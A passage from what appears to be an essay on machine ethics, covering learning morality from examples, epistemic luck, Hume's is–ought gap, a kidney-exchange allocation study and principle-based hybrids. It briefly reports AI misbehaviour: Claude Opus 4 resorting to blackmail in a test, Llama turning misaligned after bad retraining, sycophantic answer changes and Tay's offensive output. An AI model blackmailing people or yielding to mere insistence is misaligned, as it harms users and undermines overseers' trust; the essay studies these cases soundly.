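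But film of the apology, records of what happened afterwards, or practice at apologising might add it. If training "of that kind" means training only on written verdicts, the sceptic is probably right, but few developers now rely on those alone. If it includes everything a network might learn from examples and experience, nobody has shown that it must fail.

Groff and Symons claim that practical wisdom is more than a set of regularities, an objection that would apply to any training material. But a good translator's skill may also be more than a set of regularities, yet programs have learned to translate well from translators' past work.

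McDowell's example of the pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000 shows that no finite amount of teaching guarantees the right answer in the next case. This is as true of schoolchildren as of networks, so it doesn't show that training networks on examples must fail in principle. To show that, the sceptic must also claim that a network's starting point must always be worse than a child's, which is hard to defend when networks are pre-trained on human writing.

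### Right answers by luck

Even if networks learned from examples exactly as children do, their judgements would depend on the examples. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, illustrates this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 to learn from the people who talked to it. Within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", and had also said that it loved feminism. Microsoft took it down the same day.

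Tay's users taught it badly, but Olson's objection also applies to systems with good teachers. If all of a network's moral beliefs come from its training data, the true ones are true only because the data happened to be good. Philosophers call this epistemic luck, since the network would have learned the opposite just as readily from bad data.

The two-feature program depends entirely on its labels. One example labelled "wrong" raised the probability that a harmful, promise-breaking act was wrong from 0.50 to 0.82. If the label had been "not wrong", the same arithmetic would have lowered it to 0.18. Learning the correct label first gives little protection, because one later example of the same act with the label flipped lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.28.

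Olson holds that moral knowledge requires a justification that leads back to a basic principle, such as the worth of a human being. A person can learn a convention, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, only from what other people do, so she misses no deeper principle by learning it that way.

Olson turns this into a test based on the questions psychologists ask children about moral rules and conventions. Researchers would first train a system on correct judgements, then on a hostile set with the judgements reversed and false exceptions added, such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop". The system would pass if its judgements changed about conventions but not about harm. A machine can easily be trained on millions of bad examples, but putting a person through that many would take years, so most children meet nothing like the hostile set.

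None of the language model studies described so far included exactly this test, but retraining Llama on risky financial material came close. Many of Llama's answers became misaligned, although its internal pattern for honesty seemed to survive. This suggests that good early training offers some protection against bad later training, but not enough.

*Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) describes a system that learned norms from others but also had some built-in moral prohibitions and rules for reasoning about what is forbidden. After hostile training, it still judged moral situations correctly and could still learn conventions. Built-in prohibitions can therefore resist bad data, but the result doesn't show that they are correct, and a mistaken one would be just as hard to change.

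### From "is" to "ought"

A related objection rests on David Hume's view that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. Boyles (2024), in *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, applies this to machines that learn ethics from their surroundings. Such a machine collects facts, including what people approve of. The fact that most people in a town approve of beating children does not establish whether beating children is right. Boyles concludes that the machine's apparent moral judgements lack a proper basis and may have no ethical value.

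He connects this with three decisions that, according to the researcher Seth Baum, anyone combining people's moral views has to make: whose views to count, how to collect them and how to turn them into one set of values. Designers must decide, for example, whether to include children, animals or psychopaths. A machine cannot learn whose views to count from its data, because that decision determines which data to use.

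Hume was right that an "ought" can't be deduced from an "is" alone, but a network that labels an act "wrong" doesn't have to deduce the label from a fact about opinion. It may be reproducing a moral judgement, and if that judgement is true, so is the network's copy. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, contrast "Many people find deception to be unethical", which describes people, with "Lying is unethical", which is a moral claim. Delphi's training labels could be read either way, which is why its makers and critics disagreed about what its answers meant.

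Hume's point does apply to people who rely on the network. To trust its verdicts on cruelty, they must believe that the people who labeled its examples judge cruelty well, which is partly a moral belief. Kim and colleagues accept that a premise such as "machines ought to have our values no matter what" would close the gap, but they ask what could justify it. "These people are mostly right about cruelty to animals" is a more modest premise and much easier to defend. So the objection shows that bottom-up systems rest on moral assumptions that their data cannot justify, but not that those assumptions are false.

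### How people correct what they inherit

Children's moral beliefs also depend on who happens to teach them. A girl who believes that mocking a classmate is cruel might have believed the opposite if she had grown up with the family next door. If learning from other people's judgements deprived a belief of all ethical value, most human morality would have none. People seem to differ from neural networks in that they sometimes correct what they were taught, as Huckleberry Finn does, or as children in meat-eating families do when they refuse meat.

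Children have evidence that their teachers did not supply, such as a classmate's face. They can also notice that one of their beliefs conflicts with another. Olson describes how to teach a child why hitting his brother with a bat is wrong. The parent starts from something the child already accepts, that people matter, then explains that harming someone conflicts with it, and only then brings up the bat. A child who has learned the lesson this way can apply it to his parents when they harm somebody.

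Discussion with other people also helps. *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević, 2024) cites evidence that people judge others' arguments more accurately than their own and struggle to find evidence against their own opinions. In a discussion, each person needs to offer only a short argument, and the others look for its faults. Discussion also encourages consistency, because the easiest way to persuade someone is to show that a claim fits what she already believes.

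None of this works reliably. Whole societies defended slavery for centuries, and discussion among people who share a prejudice may only give them better arguments for it. A person still differs greatly from the two-feature program, because the program has nothing to check its labels against.

A language model is somewhere in between. Its training text includes writing by abolitionists as well as slaveholders, so it can produce arguments against what most people in some period believed. But it may also change its answer merely because a user insists. A model that corrected itself for good reasons would change its answer when given a sound argument, but not because a user kept repeating a bad one.

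### The same standard for machines and people

People are inconsistent, overlook things, act badly under pressure and owe much of their morality to luck, so it can seem unfair to reject machines for the same faults. Kim and colleagues cite research in which even professional ethicists' judgements were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as other people's. Hospitals hire nurses without proof that their parents taught them well, and a network that did as well as a good nurse would seem to deserve the same trust.

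This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection. A network might even do better than people in some respects. For example, the theology students were less likely to stop for the groaning man when they were late, and a network need not be under that time pressure.

People hold one another to different standards for different jobs. A ten-year-old isn't allowed to allocate kidneys, even if she is kind, and a machine likewise has to meet the standard for the job it does. There is also reason to hold a machine to a higher standard than a person doing the same job, because its mistakes can be repeated everywhere it is used. If three nurses each judge 5% of cases wrongly, independently of one another, and the hospital follows the majority, it will go wrong in about 0.7% of cases. If it instead uses three copies of one network that judges 5% of cases wrongly, all three will make the same mistakes,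 and the hospital will go wrong in 5% of cases. Real nurses share some blind spots, especially if they trained together, so the true gap would be smaller.

Equal standards must also cover what happens after a mistake. The nurse who told the daughter about the cancer would have to explain herself to the patient, and the hospital could retrain or dismiss her. When a machine makes the same mistake, someone else has to answer for it. If nobody does, the hospital is holding the machine to a lower standard than the nurse.

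### A narrow job: who gets a kidney

Another way to answer the sceptic is to give a machine a job that doesn't need open-ended competence. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) did this for kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, starting with a survey of moral opinion and ending with simulated transplants.

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to give one but is medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs trade donors. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so one of the two type-B patients will not get a kidney. Exchange programs try to arrange as many transplants as possible, but either swap gives two, so they need another way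 to choose between the type-B patients.

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 online workers which characteristics of a patient a policy morally ought to take into account, and which it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to count and 10 times as something to ignore. For health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, the figures were 53 and 5, and for other health problems, 44 and 9. Having dependants came fourth, at 18 and 5, and the researchers kept only the top three. They had mentioned age as an example in the question, which probably raised its total.

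They then described eight imaginary patients using these three characteristics. Another 289 workers saw all 28 possible pairs of patients and chose who should get a single kidney, which made 8,092 choices. To turn the choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, the method with which Kilov and colleagues compared people's and models' answers. In this version, the probability that somebody will choose patient *i* over patient *j* is

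$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the two patients' scores. The highest score is set to 1.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | No major problems | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | No major problems | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | No major problems | 0.070 |
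| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | No major problems | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

Suppose one of the type-B patients is the 30-year-old in the second row and the other is the 70-year-old in the fourth. The model predicts that about 77% of people would choose the younger one, since 0.236 ÷ (0.236 + 0.070) is 0.77. The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring who the patients are. Among the exchanges that reach that number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score, so the 30-year-old gets the kidney. The scores can never lead it to save one person instead of two. The researchers thought it wrong to use them for that choice because nobody in the survey had compared different numbers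 of patients.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, the ordinary program matched about 62% of each kind of patient. The program with scores matched about the same share overall, but matched the top-ranked kind of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind. Almost all of the change affected hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, made very little difference, so the workers' ranking of the patients mattered much more than the exact scores.

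The system needs little of what the sceptic demands. People chose the relevant features in advance, and fixed scores ensure that identical patients get identical treatment. Acting on the program's judgment takes no practical skill.

Its answers are still only as good as the survey. The workers spent an average of seven minutes making all 28 choices. They counted heavy drinking against a patient more than skin cancer in remission, and whether that is fair is a moral question. The researchers made each of Baum's three decisions when they asked online workers, gave them pairs to choose between and combined their choices into one set of scores. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using these scores on real patients, and they think a real exchange should involve patients, donors, doctors and others with a stake in it.

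It is also doubtful that each worker had a settled opinion for the survey to measure. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that individuals' answers to kidney-allocation questions were unstable, so a model built from one set of answers may not match a person's values. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) also questions whether people have stable, well-defined preferences in such cases. The average of 289 people's answers may be more stable than one person's, but that doesn't help much if people would have answered differently after thinking for longer.

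Keeping a program to a narrow job also requires someone to watch for cases it wasn't designed to handle. If one of the two patients is a single mother of three, the program has no feature for that, so a person has to notice it. A general chatbot isn't designed for a fixed set of cases, because users can ask it about anything. Narrowing the job therefore works for kidney allocation, but it gives up the open-ended competence that the sceptic was arguing about.

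### Adding principles

Freedman and colleagues call their method a hybrid because a list of approved features limits what the program can learn from people's choices. Leaving race off the list keeps the program from using race directly, though they admit that subtler biases could remain.

Kim and colleagues give principles a much larger part. In their proposal, people's judgements never decide what is right. Principles from moral philosophy determine what would have to be true for an act to be permissible, and machine learning helps to find out whether it is true. Their generalisation principle, which they take from the tradition of Kant, is

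$$\Diamond_a\, P\big(\forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\big)$$

Here *a* is the agent, *C* is the agent's reasons and *A* is the act. The arrow means that someone takes the reasons to justify the act, *P* means "it is physically possible that", and the diamond means "the agent can rationally believe that". In plain words, I must be able to believe that if everybody with my reasons did the same thing, those reasons could still hold for me and I could still act on them.

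Suppose I steal a watch because I want one and can get away with it. If everyone in that position stole, shops would tighten their security and I could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test. Using an ambulance's siren to shorten trips when there is no emergency also fails if other drivers would start to ignore sirens once every ambulance did this. Whether they would is a question of fact, and a program could learn the answer from data. The "ought" comes from the principle, so nobody has to derive it from what people do.

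This deals neatly with Hume's objection, but some of the answers are worse than the intuitions they replace. In another of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car with a second car close behind. If the driver doesn't brake, the pedestrian will be hurt. Braking could cause a crash, but their principle of respect for autonomy requires braking as long as the driver can believe there might be no crash, however unlikely that is. That seems right when the second car holds one person, as theirs does. If it were a coach full of schoolchildren and a crash were almost certain, the principle would still require braking. Most people would at least hesitate, and in this case I would trust their hesitation more than the principle.

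The proposal also doesn't remove the need for moral sensitivity. The test applies to an act together with the reasons for it, so a machine that overlooked a relevant fact would test the wrong combination.

Cecchini and colleagues would still train machines on people's intuitions, but would try to improve those intuitions first. They would ask for moral intuitions rather than personal preferences, because they think that judging morally inclines people towards cooperative solutions. Researchers would collect the intuitions in experiments designed to reduce bias. For instance, telling participants that a question is controversial can make them less overconfident, and showing them pictures of admired African Americans can weaken unconscious racial bias. These effects only have to last until the participant has answered.

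Researchers would then look for reasons that support the remaining intuitions and expose those reasons to criticism. Some intuitions would still conflict. For example, one person may think that shops should be free to use customers' data unless the customers object, while another thinks they should have to ask first. If neither view can be shown to be biased and both have good reasons behind them, Cecchini and colleagues would leave the decision to politics.

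They raise the objection of "garbage in, garbage out" themselves. Their filter should catch mistakes that everyone recognises, such as letting the wording of a question decide the answer. It is less clear how the filter would deal with age. Cecchini and colleagues mention that an engineering institute's principle against age discrimination conflicts with the common intuition that a driverless car should spare the young before the old. The workers in the kidney survey also favoured the young. This preference may be a prejudice, or it may be reasonable because young people have had less of their lives. No experiment can settle which it is, so whoever designs the filter has to take a moral position.

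The most widely used hybrids are chatbots whose developers have written down how they should behave. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 2026 version is a long essay that explains its reasons and mostly favours judgement over rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. Developers can use such documents in post-training, as in Constitutional AI.

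A principle such as "avoid harm" is too vague for a programmer to turn into code, but a language model can apply it because it learned during pre-training how people use the word "harm". Applying the principle therefore still depends heavily on examples, and a model that had learned a distorted idea of harm would apply a good constitution badly. A written principle also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Anthropic was already using a constitution when Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in the company's own test.

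A constitution makes correction easier because anybody can read it, object to a sentence and propose a better one, which nobody can do with billions of weights. The company still decides whether to accept the proposed changes.

### Do explicit principles escape the objections?

A clear advantage of a purely top-down system is that it always gives the same answer to the same description of a case. But if McDowell is right that nobody can write down a mature moral outlook as rules, it will also be consistently wrong in cases its designers did not foresee. Freedman and colleagues imagine a computer that is told to minimise harm and decides that killing all humans would do so in the long run. The system also needs to recognise harm, and people usually teach machines to do that with examples.

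Building in principles doesn't remove epistemic luck either. Olson considers the objection that such principles rest only on the say-so of the programmers, who take the place of God in the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them. Olson answers that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of one society. That is plausible for "do not harm others", but people who agree on that principle still disagree about abortion and eating meat. Cecchini and colleagues report the same pattern in ethical guidelines for AI, which largely agree on principles such as justice and privacy but differ over what those principles mean and what to do when they conflict.

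Boyles made the is–ought objection against top-down systems before he applied it to bottom-up ones. A top-down machine has a store of facts about the world and a way of ranking outcomes, and the ranking cannot be derived from the facts. If the objection counts equally against both approaches, it gives no reason to prefer either. Boyles leaves open whether hybrids do better.

Kim and colleagues would reply that their principles have independent support from moral philosophy, and that we need such principles to judge whether training data are good. But philosophers learned right from wrong from examples before they learned any theory, and they often test a principle by asking whether its results in particular cases seem acceptable, as in the case of the coach. Principles and judgments about cases therefore support each other, as they do in Rawls's reflective equilibrium.

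Explicit principles are easier to inspect than weights, but only if somebody publishes them with their reasons. Freedman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that committees often set the priorities in real kidney exchanges in an ad hoc and opaque way. Under the American policy they describe, priority depended partly on whether a patient had once donated an organ and which hospital had registered the patient and donor. Most people could guess why past donors were favoured, but a patient who lost a tie because of her hospital would have to ask the committee why the hospital mattered.
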